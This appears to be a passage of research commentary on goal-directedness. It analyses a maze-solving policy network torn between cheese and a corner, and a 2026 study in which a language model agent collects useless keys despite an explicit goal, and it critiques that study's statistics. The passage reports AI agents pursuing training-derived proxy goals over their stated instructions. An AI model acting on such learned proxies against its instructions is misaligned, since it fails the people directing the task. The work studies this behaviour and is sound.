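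In one maze in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, the cheese was near the top-right corner and the mouse took a four-square detour to get it. In another, the cheese was further from the corner and the mouse wouldn't take a two-square detour. If the cheese had one fixed value, measured in steps, that value would have to be both at least four and less than two. The value must therefore depend on the situation, assuming these two mazes are typical and the mouse could see and reach the cheese equally well in both.

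The example is evidence against a fixed value for the cheese, but not against the single function with $k$ and $c$, which also makes cheese near the corner more attractive. Touching the cheese ends the episode, so the mouse gives up the corner altogether rather than just a few steps, and the example isn't a pure detour test. An experimenter could instead make the cheese disappear when the mouse touches it and let the episode continue. If the mouse collected the cheese and then went on to the corner, both would evidently influence it.

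As in the decoy tests, the experimenter should also run the level without the cue and with the cue on the other side of the path.

More recently, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a small grid and told it to move to a goal square one step at a time. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

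The second figure is less striking than it seems, because a random move brings an agent closer to a diagonally placed key about half the time. The model also made few inefficient moves, since 97.2 per cent of its moves were optimal. Still, the key seems to have distracted the model from a goal that its instructions stated explicitly. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in games. If so, the location goal came from the prompt and the key's influence came from earlier training, whereas the maze network learned both from the same rewards.

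In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of attempts. This shows at most that the key can influence the model's choice between otherwise equal paths, not that the model would take a longer path to get it. The researchers also ran the same grids without the key but don't report how often the model took that path in those runs. If it already preferred that path, the key had less influence than the 67.3 per cent suggests.
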